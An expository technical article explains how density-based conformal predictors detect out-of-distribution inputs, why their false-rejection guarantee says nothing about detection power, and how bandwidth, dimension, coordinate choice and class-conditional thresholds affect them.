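# Out-of-distribution detection with density-based conformal predictors, and why they reject valid inputs

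## Scores, conformal p-values and the two errors of a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. A classifier assigns one of its known labels to every input, even when none of them fits, so engineers often put a detector in front of it to reject unfamiliar inputs. A density-based conformal predictor is one such detector. It estimates how dense the training data are around a new input, then ranks that estimate against the estimates for a set of known good examples. This ranking limits how often the detector rejects inputs it should accept, but it does not guarantee that the detector catches any minimum number of OOD inputs.

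*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses images of plankton and suspended particles from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. The classifiers recognize 54 categories, including jellyfish, which can clog the outlets of a nuclear power plant when they multiply. Other images show bubbles, drifting particles, body fragments and 26 categories of related organisms outside those 54. Without a detector, a classifier would assign every bubble to one of its 54 categories.

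A *valid* input, or in-distribution input, comes from the distribution that the training data represent. An *OOD* input comes from some other distribution. Both definitions depend on where the input comes from, not how it looks. A picture of a blurred jellyfish at an odd angle is valid if the training distribution sometimes produces such pictures, and a picture of a bubble is OOD even if it looks like a jellyfish. A detector makes mistakes because it can use only the input's appearance.

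### One threshold, two errors

A *conformity score* is a number that is higher the more an input resembles the training data. The detector rejects an input if its score falls below a threshold. Many papers instead use a *nonconformity score*, which has the opposite sign, so a higher score means the input differs more from the training data.

A detector makes a *false rejection* when it rejects a valid input and a *missed detection* when it accepts an OOD input. The false rejection rate is the share of valid inputs it rejects. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of OOD inputs it rejects.

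Suppose a test set holds ten valid and ten OOD inputs, and their scores happen to be the whole numbers from 1 to 20, each occurring once. The OOD inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 17, and the valid inputs have the remaining scores. Four possible thresholds give these outcomes:

| Reject scores at or below | False rejections (of 10 valid) | Missed detections (of 10 OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
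| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 17 | 7 | 0 |

The two groups' scores overlap. Raising the threshold can only add rejections, and where the scores overlap it adds them from both groups, so the choice of threshold trades one error against the other. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for OOD detectors in general. Lowering both errors at once requires a different score that ranks the inputs better.

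### Density and exchangeability

A density-based detector scores an input by its estimated probability density. In a continuous distribution, any single exact value has probability zero, so the density gives probability per unit of length, area or volume. The density at a point times the size of a small region around it is roughly the probability of landing in that region. For the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is about 0.40 at 0, 0.054 at 2 and 0.0044 at 3. An observation is therefore about ninety times as likely to land in a small region around 0 as in a region of the same size around 3. A density can exceed 1 because it is not itself a probability. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that range.

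Density is an intuitive conformity score because it is high where training examples are close together and low where they are sparse. The true density of plankton photographs is unknown, so the detector uses an estimate from the training data. The ranking step remains valid even if that estimate is poor.

The ranking step does require *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Informally, the values are equally likely to appear in any order, so someone who saw them unordered could not work out which one arrived last. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence is not required. For example, drawing an ace first from a shuffled deck makes an ace on the second draw less likely, but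 the cards are still exchangeable because every order has the same probability.

The assumption fails easily in practice. Successive readings from a machine depend on their order in time, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that such serial dependence breaks the symmetry, and so does systematic dependence on location. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) give the example of a team that collects its calibration images in the morning and runs the system in the afternoon, when the light has changed and more people are eating lunch. The team might well regard the afternoon images as valid inputs, but the guarantee below does not cover them.

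### The split conformal p-value

The name "split" refers to a division of the known valid data into two parts that do not overlap. The training part serves to fit the score, for instance a density estimate, and from then on the scoring function stays fixed. The other part is the *calibration set*, n valid examples whose only job is to supply scores for comparison. When a new input arrives, the detector computes its score, counts the calibration scores at or below it, and forms the *conformal p-value*:

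p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

The p-value is the new score's rank as a fraction, and a small value means that the input looks unusual compared with the calibration examples. The detector rejects the input when p is at or below a chosen *rejection level*, α. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this p-value formula for scores that are low for outliers. For a nonconformity score, which is high for outliers, the formula should instead count the calibration scores at or above the new one. This direction is easy to get wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) defines a score that is high for OOD inputs, but its printed formula counts the calibration scores at or below the new one, which would give the most unusual inputs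 the largest p-values.

The guarantee is that a valid input has p at or below α with probability at most α. The proof needs nothing but ranks, and *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives it in a few lines. Take the n calibration inputs together with one new valid input. None of them played any part in fitting the score, so a single fixed function turns n + 1 exchangeable inputs into n + 1 exchangeable scores. Suppose for the moment that no two scores are equal. Sort them from lowest to highest, and let R be the position of the new score. Exchangeability makes every position equally likely, so R equals each of the numbers 1, 2, …, n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). Exactly R − 1 calibration scores lie below the new one, and therefore

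p = R / (n + 1).

The detector rejects when R is at most α(n + 1). The number of positions that satisfy this is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, and each has probability 1/(n + 1). The chance of rejection is thus

(α(n + 1), rounded down) / (n + 1),

which cannot exceed α. Ties do no harm. If some calibration scores equal the new one, the formula counts all of them, which raises p and makes rejection rarer.

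The probability in this statement is averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Bates and colleagues stress that one particular calibration set can therefore give a rate higher than α.

The proof depends on keeping training and calibration data separate. A density estimate could have a narrow spike at every example used to fit it and almost no density in between. If it were fitted to the calibration set, every calibration example would get a high score and nearly every new input a low one, so the detector would reject almost all valid inputs. If it were fitted to separate training data instead, new valid inputs and calibration inputs would get equally poor scores, and the bound would hold.

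Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and α = 0.05. The scores are logarithms of estimated densities, which preserve the ranking, and the two lowest calibration scores are −9.1 and −7.4. A new input that scores −9.8 has no calibration score at or below it, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 and the detector rejects it. An input that scores −8.0 has one calibration score below it, so p = 2/20 = 0.10 and the detector accepts it, even though its estimated density is lower than that of 18 of the 19 calibration examples. The detector rejects only inputs that score below all 19, and a valid input scores that low with probability exactly 1/20.

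Nineteen is also the smallest number of calibration examples with which the detector can reject anything at this level. With 18, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053. At α = 0.01 the minimum is 99 examples. The p-value can only be a multiple of 1/(n + 1), and Hennhöfer and colleagues note this coarseness as a practical drawback of small calibration sets.

The guarantee depends on the 1 that the formula adds to the numerator and denominator. Without it, p would be the fraction of calibration scores at or below the new one, and an input scoring below all 19 would have p = 0. A user who set α = 0.01 would then reject every such input. Valid inputs score that low 5% of the time, which is five times the rate the user chose. Adding 1 counts the new input in its own comparison group, as the rank argument requires.

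Angelopoulos and Bates use an equivalent procedure for outlier detection, in which the detector fixes a cutoff once from the sorted calibration scores instead of computing a p-value for each input. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, it rejects any input that scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score. The conformal step therefore sets the threshold in the earlier table but does not change how the score ranks inputs.

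### Why a useless score also passes

The proof assumes that the new input is valid. An OOD input's score need not be equally likely to fall in every position, so the proof does not apply to it. Its p-value may be tiny or close to 1, depending on the score and the kind of OOD input.

A detector can satisfy the guarantee and still miss most or all OOD inputs. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the input. Valid and OOD inputs alike then have p at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, so the detector misses at least 95% of OOD inputs. If the score is the same constant for every input, all scores tie, p is always 1, and the detector accepts everything. The worst case is a score that is higher on every OOD input than on any valid one. The detector then still rejects at most 5% of valid inputs on average, but it rejects no OOD inputs. Experience with deep generative models has shown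 that this case is realistic.

Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that conformal prediction in general keeps its guarantee even when the score is random noise, but the output is then useless. A detector's "5% conformal guarantee" limits how often it raises false alarms, but doesn't measure how well it detects OOD inputs. Measuring that requires testing the detector on OOD inputs, and the result holds only for the kinds of OOD input tested.

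### Measuring detection: AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR

Researchers usually report two figures from such tests. One is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate at every threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid input has a higher conformity score than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. In the example with twenty scores, the valid input scores higher in 81 of the 100 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what a random score achieves, as *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) explains.

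Converting scores to conformal p-values keeps their order, apart from new ties, so it hardly changes the AUROC. The AUROC is therefore a fair summary of what the score contributes. It is less useful to someone who has to run the detector at one threshold, because it includes thresholds that nobody would choose, such as those that reject half of all valid inputs.

The other common metric is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It is written as FPR at 95% TPR, FPR@95 or FPR95. Its meaning depends on which class the researcher calls "positive", and papers differ on this.

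| Positive class | The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector | The reported FPR is the share of |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | accepts 95% of valid inputs | OOD inputs that the detector accepts |
| OOD inputs | rejects 95% of OOD inputs | valid inputs that the detector rejects |

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and the widely used benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treat valid inputs as positive. Novello and colleagues and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treat OOD or anomalous inputs as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also calls OOD inputs positive, but it takes its FPR@95 at the point where 95% of the valid data pass, so its figure is presumably the share of OOD inputs accepted, despite that label. The AUROC stays the same if the positive class and the direction of the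 score are both reversed, because it is still the probability that a valid input looks more familiar than an OOD one.

The two versions of FPR95 can give very different results. On the twenty scores above, any threshold that accepts at least 95% of valid inputs also accepts at least 6 of the 10 OOD inputs, or 60%. Any threshold that rejects at least 95% of OOD inputs also rejects at least 7 of the 10 valid ones, or 70%. Han and colleagues computed both versions for 22 detection methods, including one named OpenMax. On the 26 categories of related organisms, OpenMax accepted 89.04% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of valid images. At the threshold that rejects 95% of OOD images, it rejected only 17.32% of the valid ones. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 90.35%. OpenMax ranks second to last among the 22 methods by the first version of FPR95 and third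 by the second.

A detector that assigns random scores gets about 95% on either version, because it can accept 95% of one class only by accepting about 95% of the other. A result near 95% is therefore a failure, even though such a high number may look good.

For a conformal detector with α = 0.05, the version with valid inputs as positive is the closer match. It fixes the false rejection rate at about 5%, as the calibration set does on average, and measures the share of OOD inputs accepted at that setting. The other version measures how many valid inputs a user would have to reject to catch nearly all OOD inputs of a particular kind. Finding that threshold requires examples of those OOD inputs, which a calibration set doesn't contain.

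## Using a density level set as the region of accepted inputs

A rejection rule divides the possible inputs into an accepted region and a rejected region. If the conformity score is a density, the accepted region is a *density level set*, the set of all points where the density is at or above a threshold. Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2013), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets*, combined such level sets with conformal prediction. Their regions contain a new valid input with probability at least 1 − α under any distribution. If the density is smooth enough, the regions approach the smallest ones with that property as the sample grows.

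### Kernel density estimates and bandwidth

Lei and colleagues use a kernel density estimate as the conformity score. The method puts a small bump, the kernel K, on each of the n sample points Y₁, …, Yₙ and adds up the bumps. At a point u in d dimensions, the estimate is

p̂(u) = [K((u − Y₁)/h) + … + K((u − Yₙ)/h)] / (n hᵈ).

A common choice for K is the bell curve. The *bandwidth* h sets the width of the bumps. If h is very small, the estimate is a row of separate spikes, and if h is very large, it is one broad hump that hides the structure of the data.

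Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a sample from a mixture of two normal distributions and bandwidths of 0.1, 1 and 10. Every bandwidth gives a region that meets the guarantee, but the regions are larger when the bandwidth is too small or too large. They therefore split the sample in half, build a region from the first half with each candidate bandwidth, and keep the bandwidth whose region has the smallest volume (length in one dimension, area in two). They then build the final region from the second half. The guarantee still holds because the points in that half had no influence on the choice of bandwidth.

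### From the estimate to an accepted region

The simplest construction is the split version from the previous section, with p̂ as the score and the k-th lowest calibration score as the cutoff, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. As *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (2025) points out, this takes little computation because the model needs training only once. However, the density estimate cannot use the calibration examples.

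Lei and colleagues mainly study a version that uses all n examples for both jobs, often called full conformal prediction. To test an input y, it takes these steps:

1. Add y to the sample, which now has n + 1 points.
2. Estimate the density again from all n + 1 points.
3. Evaluate this new estimate at each of the n + 1 points.
4. Take as the p-value the share of points whose estimated density is at or below that of y.

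Spikes at the sample points do no harm here, because y gets one too. Its own bump adds K(0)/((n + 1)hᵈ) to the estimate at y, and every other sample point gets the same amount from its own bump. The procedure treats all n + 1 points alike, so the rank argument applies when y is valid. An earlier version of the work, Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011), in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, notes that the guarantee holds even if the distribution has no density at all. (Both versions accept an input whose p-value equals the cutoff, which makes their rule one rank more lenient than the rule in the previous section.)

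In an extreme case, the kernel counts the sample points within distance h, and h is smaller than the distance between any two sample points. Each sample point then has a count of 1, from itself. After y is added to the sample, no point has a higher count than y, so p equals 1. The detector therefore accepts every input, as it would with a constant score.

The drawback of the augmented version is that it needs a new density estimate for every input. Lei and colleagues avoid this with a "sandwich lemma", which holds for kernels that are highest at their centre. Sort the sample by the ordinary estimate p̂, and let t be the k-th lowest value. The augmented region then always lies between two level sets of p̂:

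- the inner set, where p̂ is at least t;
- the outer set, where p̂ is at least t − ψ/(n hᵈ), with ψ the difference between the kernel's highest and lowest values.

The outer set contains the augmented region, so it has the same guarantee, and it needs only one density estimate. The inner set, which earlier statisticians had used, has no such guarantee. In simulations with 100 points from a two-dimensional mixture and a target of 10% false rejections, the inner set rejected 13.9% of valid points, the augmented region 11.4%, and the outer set 9.3%. The theorem rules out an average above 10% for the augmented region, so its excess must come from chance or from approximations in the simulation.

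### Why the level set is the smallest region

Take an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and let α = 0.05. The two peaks might be two kinds of object, for which a classifier could also estimate separate densities. With plenty of data, a density score and a score based on closeness to the overall mean, which is 0, give these regions:

| Conformity score | Accepted region | Total length | Input at 0 | Input at 4.8 |
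|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | [−4.96, −1.04] and [1.04, 4.96] | 7.84 | rejects | accepts |
| Closeness to the mean | [−4.64, 4.64] | 9.29 | accepts | rejects |

Both detectors reject 5% of valid inputs. The density at 0 is about 0.0044, below the threshold of about 0.029, so the density detector rejects 0. The other detector ranks 0 as the most normal input possible, although valid inputs almost never occur there.

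The density region is shorter than the single interval because it covers only the places where valid inputs are common. Removing the stretch between −1.04 and 1.04 from the single interval shortens it by 2.08 units and excludes 2.5% of the valid inputs. Extending the outer ends from ±4.64 to ±4.96 then brings in another 2.5% but adds only 0.63 units.

The same exchange proves the general result. Let C be the level set where the density is at least t, and suppose it holds exactly 1 − α of the probability. Let D be any other region that holds at least as much. Then the part of D outside C holds at least as much probability as the part of C outside D. Since the density is below t outside C and at least t inside it, the part of D outside C also needs at least as much volume, so D cannot be smaller than C. This *minimum-volume property* requires that the points with density exactly t take up no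 volume.

Statisticians use the same property to predict an unknown quantity from known ones, using the density of the unknown quantity given the known values. *CD-split and HPD-split* (2020) reports that these density-based regions are considerably smaller than interval-based ones, and illustrates the difference with a two-peaked example.

### What the consistency result assumes

The minimum-volume property applies to the level set of the true density, which the detector does not have. Lei and colleagues prove that the augmented region, the inner set and the outer set all converge to this true level set, but their proof requires assumptions that the false rejection bound does not.

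The first assumption is that the density is smooth. A number β measures its smoothness, and the kernel must suit β. The second is that the density is neither too flat nor too steep near the threshold t. Formally, for small ε, the probability of drawing a point with density at most t + ε must differ from α by between c₁|ε|^γ and c₂|ε|^γ, where c₁, c₂ and γ are positive constants. If the density had a plateau at t, a tiny estimation error could move the whole plateau into or out of the region. If the density were very steep there, few sample points would have densities near t, so the threshold would be hard to estimate accurately.

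With a bandwidth proportional to (log n / n)^(1/(2β+d)), the volume on which the estimated and true regions disagree is, up to constants, at most

(log n / n)^(βγ/(2β+d)) + (log n / n)^(1/2).

For β = 2 and γ = 1, the first exponent is 2/5 in one dimension and 1/6 in eight dimensions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in eight.

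The method can work well as a detector, as Lei and colleagues showed on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer Dataset, which describes 458 benign and 241 malignant cases by nine features each. They reduced the features to two coordinates by principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They built the region from 358 benign cases with α = 0.05, then tested it on the other 100 benign cases and on the malignant cases, which served as OOD inputs. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The augmented version accepted 95.1% of the benign test cases and only 1.4% of the malignant ones, so its detection rate was 98.6%. The outer set accepted 4.2% of the malignant cases because its extra margin makes it larger.

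### From low density to out-of-distribution

The case for using such a region as an OOD detector is that an input with low density probably came from somewhere else. This inference needs three premises:

- OOD inputs mostly fall where valid inputs have low density.
- The density estimate puts points in the right order.
- Volume in the chosen coordinates is the right yardstick for density.

A source of OOD data can produce inputs anywhere, including where valid inputs are dense. OOD data therefore need not have a lower density under a model of the in-distribution data, although *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, describes lower density as the usual expectation. In the two-peak example, a source whose outputs all lie close to 3 would produce inputs at the top of a peak. The detector would accept all of them, even if it used the exact density of valid inputs.

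According to a commentary by appliedAI TransferLab, a density score is reasonable when OOD inputs overlap little with valid ones, are rare, and are not concentrated in one place. The extreme case of the last condition is a uniform spread over the whole input space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the density of valid inputs then gives the highest possible AUROC. This follows from the minimum-volume property, because the share of uniform OOD inputs that a detector accepts is the volume of its accepted region divided by the total volume. The detector with the smallest accepted region therefore catches the most. With OOD inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, the density detector in the example catches 61% of them and the closeness detector 54%.

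### Ordering errors and high dimension

A density estimate can be badly wrong in absolute terms and still give the right region, because the calibration step uses only the order of the scores. Ohn (2026) makes this precise in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* for regions that predict one quantity from others. The shape of such a region wastes volume only where the estimate reverses the order of points across the threshold, so mistakes among points well inside the region do no harm. If the estimate's largest error near the threshold is r, and its errors elsewhere are not too large, the wasted volume is at most of order r², apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases.

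Too large a bandwidth can cause this kind of reversal. With a bell-shaped kernel of bandwidth 3 and unlimited data, the estimate for the two-peak mixture has a single peak at 0. The smoothing widens each normal distribution from a standard deviation of 1 to about 3.16, and two equal normals merge into one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Estimated density then falls steadily with distance from 0, so the calibrated region is [−4.64, 4.64], the same as when inputs were scored by closeness to the mean. The detector still rejects 5% of valid inputs, but it now accepts an input at 0.

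A better bandwidth h solves this in one dimension, but in many dimensions there may be no good bandwidth. The lecture slides *Multivariate kernel density estimation* (2025) bound the estimate's mean squared error by the sum of two terms, one proportional to h^(2β) and the other to 1/(n hᵈ). The first term comes from blurring and shrinks as h does. The second comes from having few sample points nearby and grows as h shrinks, since n hᵈ is roughly proportional to the number of points under one bump. With h = 0.1, hᵈ is 0.1 in one dimension and 10⁻⁸ in eight.

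*The curse of dimensionality*, a set of lecture notes, converts this bound into sample sizes for β = 2. To match the error bound that 100 points give in one dimension, an estimate needs 631 points in three dimensions and 63,096 in eight. The simulations of Lei and colleagues show the effect from a single extra dimension. They took their two-dimensional mixture and added a third coordinate, an independent normal variable that said nothing about the other two. The table shows how much larger the augmented region was than the smallest possible region, with α = 0.1:

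| Sample size | Excess area in two dimensions | Excess volume in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 76% |
| 200 | 22% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 19% |

The false rejection rate in three dimensions stayed between 8% and 10% throughout, but the region grew, so it could accept more OOD inputs.

Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, analyse how a kernel density estimate behaves when the dimension is large compared with the logarithm of the sample size. One of their examples has 164 points from a normal distribution in 51 dimensions. For that ratio of log sample size to dimension, their theory predicts that the estimate behaves like an ordinary average over many points if the bandwidth is above about 1.61. If it is below about 1.37, a few of the nearest points contribute almost the whole sum. In the cases they study, the best bandwidth, as measured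 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimate and the true density, is in the range where a few points dominate.

A kernel density score then depends mostly on the distance to the nearest training examples. This distance can still be a useful conformity score, and Lei and colleagues suggest using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour for data on which kernel estimates do poorly. Deep generative models can also estimate the density of images, but they make ordering errors too.

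### Changing the coordinates

Suppose that the detector somehow has the exact density, so no estimation error remains. It can still fail, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates f loses no information about any input, but it can stretch the space in some places and compress it in others. Density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f compresses it. In one dimension the rule is

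density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|.

In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which is the local factor by which f changes volume, takes the place of f′(x).

Consider a machine that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1, where a side of length x has density 2x, so large cubes are common. An inspector could record the side of each cube, the area of one face or the volume. Each of these numbers determines the other two. But a detector that knows the exact density and rejects the 5% of valid cubes with the lowest density behaves differently in each case:

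| Recorded quantity | Density for a cube of side x | Cubes that the detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 2x | the smallest, with sides below 0.22 |
| Face area, x² | 1 | none, because all densities are equal |
| Volume, x³ | 2/(3x) | the largest, with sides above 0.97 |

All three detectors keep false rejections at or below 5%, so the conformal guarantee is no reason to prefer one over another, but they flag completely different cubes as unusual.

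Changing a feature's units multiplies the exact density by the same constant everywhere, so the ranking of points by density stays the same. The ranking can change under a kernel estimate that uses one bandwidth for all features. For example, recording one feature in millimetres instead of metres makes its differences a thousand times larger, and that feature then dominates the distances between points.

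The densities for face area are all equal because x² is also the share of cubes with sides shorter than x. Replacing a measurement with the share of the population below it always gives a uniform distribution, and Le Lan and Dinh use a version of this step that works in any number of dimensions. They also prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere, an invertible change of coordinates can give the points almost any continuous set of density values, including one that reverses their original order. In two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

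Their example with coloured pixels needs no artificial change of coordinates. Almost all the pixels are near-black, spread over a fairly large range of colour values. About one pixel in a thousand is white, but the white range is a thousand times smaller, so black and white have the same density. About one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with a tenth of that density. The white pixels stand out to a person looking at the image, but a density detector accepts white as readily as black and can flag only the dark grey.

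### Choosing a representation

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, given unlimited data, a detector's results should not change under an invertible change of the input's coordinates. Density detectors violate this principle. According to a commentary by appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they did not accept the principle, and TransferLab agrees with them.

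Its argument is a story about physicists who study a new particle. The particle's state is a number between 0 and 1, and all states are equally common except in one short interval, where the density is half as high. The physicists want to find that interval but cannot measure states directly. They can only tell which of two particles has the higher state, so they compare each particle with many others and record the share that are lower. These shares are uniformly distributed wherever the interval lies, so they cannot be used to find it, although direct measurements could. A detector that obeyed the principle, however, would have to flag the same particles whether it was given direct measurements or the recorded shares, so it would miss the interval in both cases. In one dimension, such a detector can only reject percentiles that someone fixed before seeing any data.

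This is a convincing reason to reject the principle, but the dependence on coordinates remains. The practical answer is to choose a representation in which equal volumes are meaningful for the task. Le Lan and Dinh cite Bishop's interpretation of a density score as a comparison between the density of valid inputs and a uniform background. On this interpretation, using a cube's side length as the coordinate assumes that faulty cubes would be spread evenly over side lengths, while using its volume assumes that they would be spread evenly over volumes. An engineer who knows how the machine fails can choose between these assumptions.

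A detector can make the assumption explicit by using as its score the density of valid inputs divided by the density of a stated background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If the background is uniform in side length, its density in terms of volume is 1/(3x²), and the ratio is 2x whether the inspector records sides or volumes, so the detector rejects the smallest cubes either way. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) counts this invariance among the main advantages of likelihood ratios, and advises significant care over the representation when a method looks for low density alone. The ratio still requires a guess about where OOD inputs fall. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) also warns that the methods researchers use to generate a background often depend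 on the representation, for example when they replace randomly chosen pixels with uniform noise.

The choice of representation can be well founded for a physical measurement with a known failure mechanism. It is harder to defend for photographs, because their pixel values depend on the camera's sensor, its processing and any later resizing, and nobody designed these to make equal volumes equally suspicious. Lei and colleagues also chose a representation when they replaced nine medical features with two principal components. Their detection rate of 98.6% applies to density in those two coordinates, and the same cases could rank differently in others.

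## Classifiers that answer with an empty label set

When valid inputs belong to known classes, a density detector can use their labels. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, build a separate density level set for each class instead of one region for all valid inputs. Their classifier returns every label whose region contains the input, which may be one label, several or none (the *empty set*). An empty set means that the input does not resemble the training examples of any class.

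Allowing empty label sets separates two kinds of uncertainty. The classifier gives several labels to an ambiguous input, which fits several classes, and none to an unfamiliar input, which fits no class. For one photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, it returned Shetland sheepdog, collie and, implausibly, toilet. Some earlier designers of conformal classifiers tried to avoid empty sets, but Hechtlinger and colleagues treat them as a useful warning.

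### One threshold for each class

Let p(x|y) be the density of an input x among examples with label y. For each class, the split version of the method takes these steps:

1. Divide the examples of the class into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Fit a density estimate p̂(x|y) to the training part.
3. Evaluate the estimate on the held-out part, and set the threshold t_y so that about a share α of these scores lie below it.

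For a new input x, the classifier returns every label y for which p̂(x|y) is at least t_y. This amounts to running the conformal detector once per class and including the label if the input's p-value among the examples of that class is above α.

*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) credits Vovk with proposing in 2012 to calibrate each class separately, and explains that a single threshold for all classes can cover some classes much better than others. Other methods for classification with outliers, such as the BCOPS algorithm in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025), also compute a conformity score for each class.

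Because each class is handled independently, an engineer can add or remove one without retraining the others, and can choose a different α for each. But every class needs enough held-out examples, at least 19 at α = 0.05. If even one class has fewer, no input can fail that class's test, so the classifier includes its label in every set and never returns an empty one. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest leaving the labels of very small classes out of the sets. The classifier can then return an empty set as a warning again, but valid inputs from those classes never get their true label.

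The exact cutoff also matters slightly. Hechtlinger and colleagues define t_y as the largest value that at least a fraction 1 − α of the scores meet or exceed, and state that this gives the split version an exact guarantee at every sample size. With 100 held-out examples and α = 0.05, t_y is the sixth-lowest score. A new example of the class scores below it with probability 6/101, or 5.9%, which is above the allowed 5%. Using the fifth-lowest score, as the conformal p-value does, lowers the probability to 5/101 and restores the guarantee.

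### Class probabilities and class densities

Most classifiers estimate p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. Bayes' rule relates it to the class density:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is the share of class y in the data, and p(x) is the density of the input across all classes. Hechtlinger and colleagues argue that both extra factors do harm when the classifier outputs a set of labels.

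The factor p(y) puts rare classes at a disadvantage. Suppose class A makes up 99% of the data and class B 1%, and an input has density 0.02 under A and 0.2 under B. The density is ten times as high under B, but the input's probability of being B is only about 9%. That probability is appropriate for choosing a single label, but it is a poor reason to leave B out of a set of labels that fit the input.

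Division by p(x) causes the larger problem for OOD detection, because it makes the probabilities add up to 1 however strange the input is. For example, *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) replaces the softmax, the usual final step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, with a weighted vote of the training examples. Each example's weight falls with its distance from the input in a space the network has learned. The probability of a class is the total weight of its examples divided by the total weight of all examples. If an input close to the training data collects a weight of 8 from class A and 2 from class B, its probability of being A is 80%. A distant input that collects 0.0008 and 0.0002 also gets 80%, because the division removes the ten-thousandfold difference in weight.

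Hechtlinger and colleagues show the same effect on the Iris dataset, a standard collection of measurements from three species of flower. They used only sepal length and petal length so that they could map each classifier's predictions in two dimensions. A support vector machine assigned almost the whole map to one species, while a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned one species to an endless strip between the other two. The two classifiers agreed reasonably well where there were flowers, but elsewhere both made confident predictions that the data could not justify. The density method returned an empty label set over most of the map.

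A conformal classifier can also use p(y|x) as its score and return every label whose probability is above a calibrated threshold. Such a classifier sometimes returns empty sets too, but in different places. Take two equally common classes, A and B, each with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. With the exact densities and probabilities, the two scores lead to these answers:

| Centres of A and B | α | Input | Set from class probabilities | Set from class densities |
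|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0.05 | 0 | empty | empty |
| −3 and 3 | 0.05 | 10 | B | empty |
| −1 and 1 | 0.05 | 0 | A and B | A and B |
| −1 and 1 | 0.05 | 10 | B | empty |
| −1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0 | empty | A and B |
| −1 and 1 | 0.3 | 10 | B | empty |

An input at 10 is at least seven standard deviations from either centre, yet its probability of being B is almost exactly 1. No threshold on that probability can exclude it while accepting typical members of B. Thresholding probabilities produces empty sets only in the middle, where A and B are about equally likely. When the centres are at −1 and 1, many valid inputs fall in the middle and could belong to either class. The sensible answer there is both labels, but Hechtlinger and colleagues object that this is where probability thresholds are most likely to give none.

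Class probabilities have the advantage of smaller label sets. Sadinle and colleagues had proved that thresholding them gives the smallest average set of any classifier with the same coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label. With centres at −1 and 1 and α = 0.05, the average set holds 1.31 labels with probabilities and 1.43 with densities. The density sets are larger because their regions end where the data end.

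*Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures* (2023) calibrated probability thresholds on ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a target coverage of 90%, then applied them to several altered versions of the collection. Coverage fell below the target on all of them, and the average label set grew. Most of the altered images still had a correct label among the known classes, so larger sets were a reasonable response. But a user relying on empty sets to flag unfamiliar images would have had little warning.

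### Empty sets as false rejections

For a valid input X with true label Y, the conformal guarantee says that the set C(X) omits Y with probability at most α. An empty set omits every label, including the true one. It follows that

P(C(X) is empty) ≤ P(Y is not in C(X)) ≤ α.

The false rejection rate is therefore at most α. The bound needs no correction for the number of classes, even with 1,000 thresholds, because a valid input is accepted if it passes any one of them. Since each class has its own threshold, the bound also holds on average within each class.

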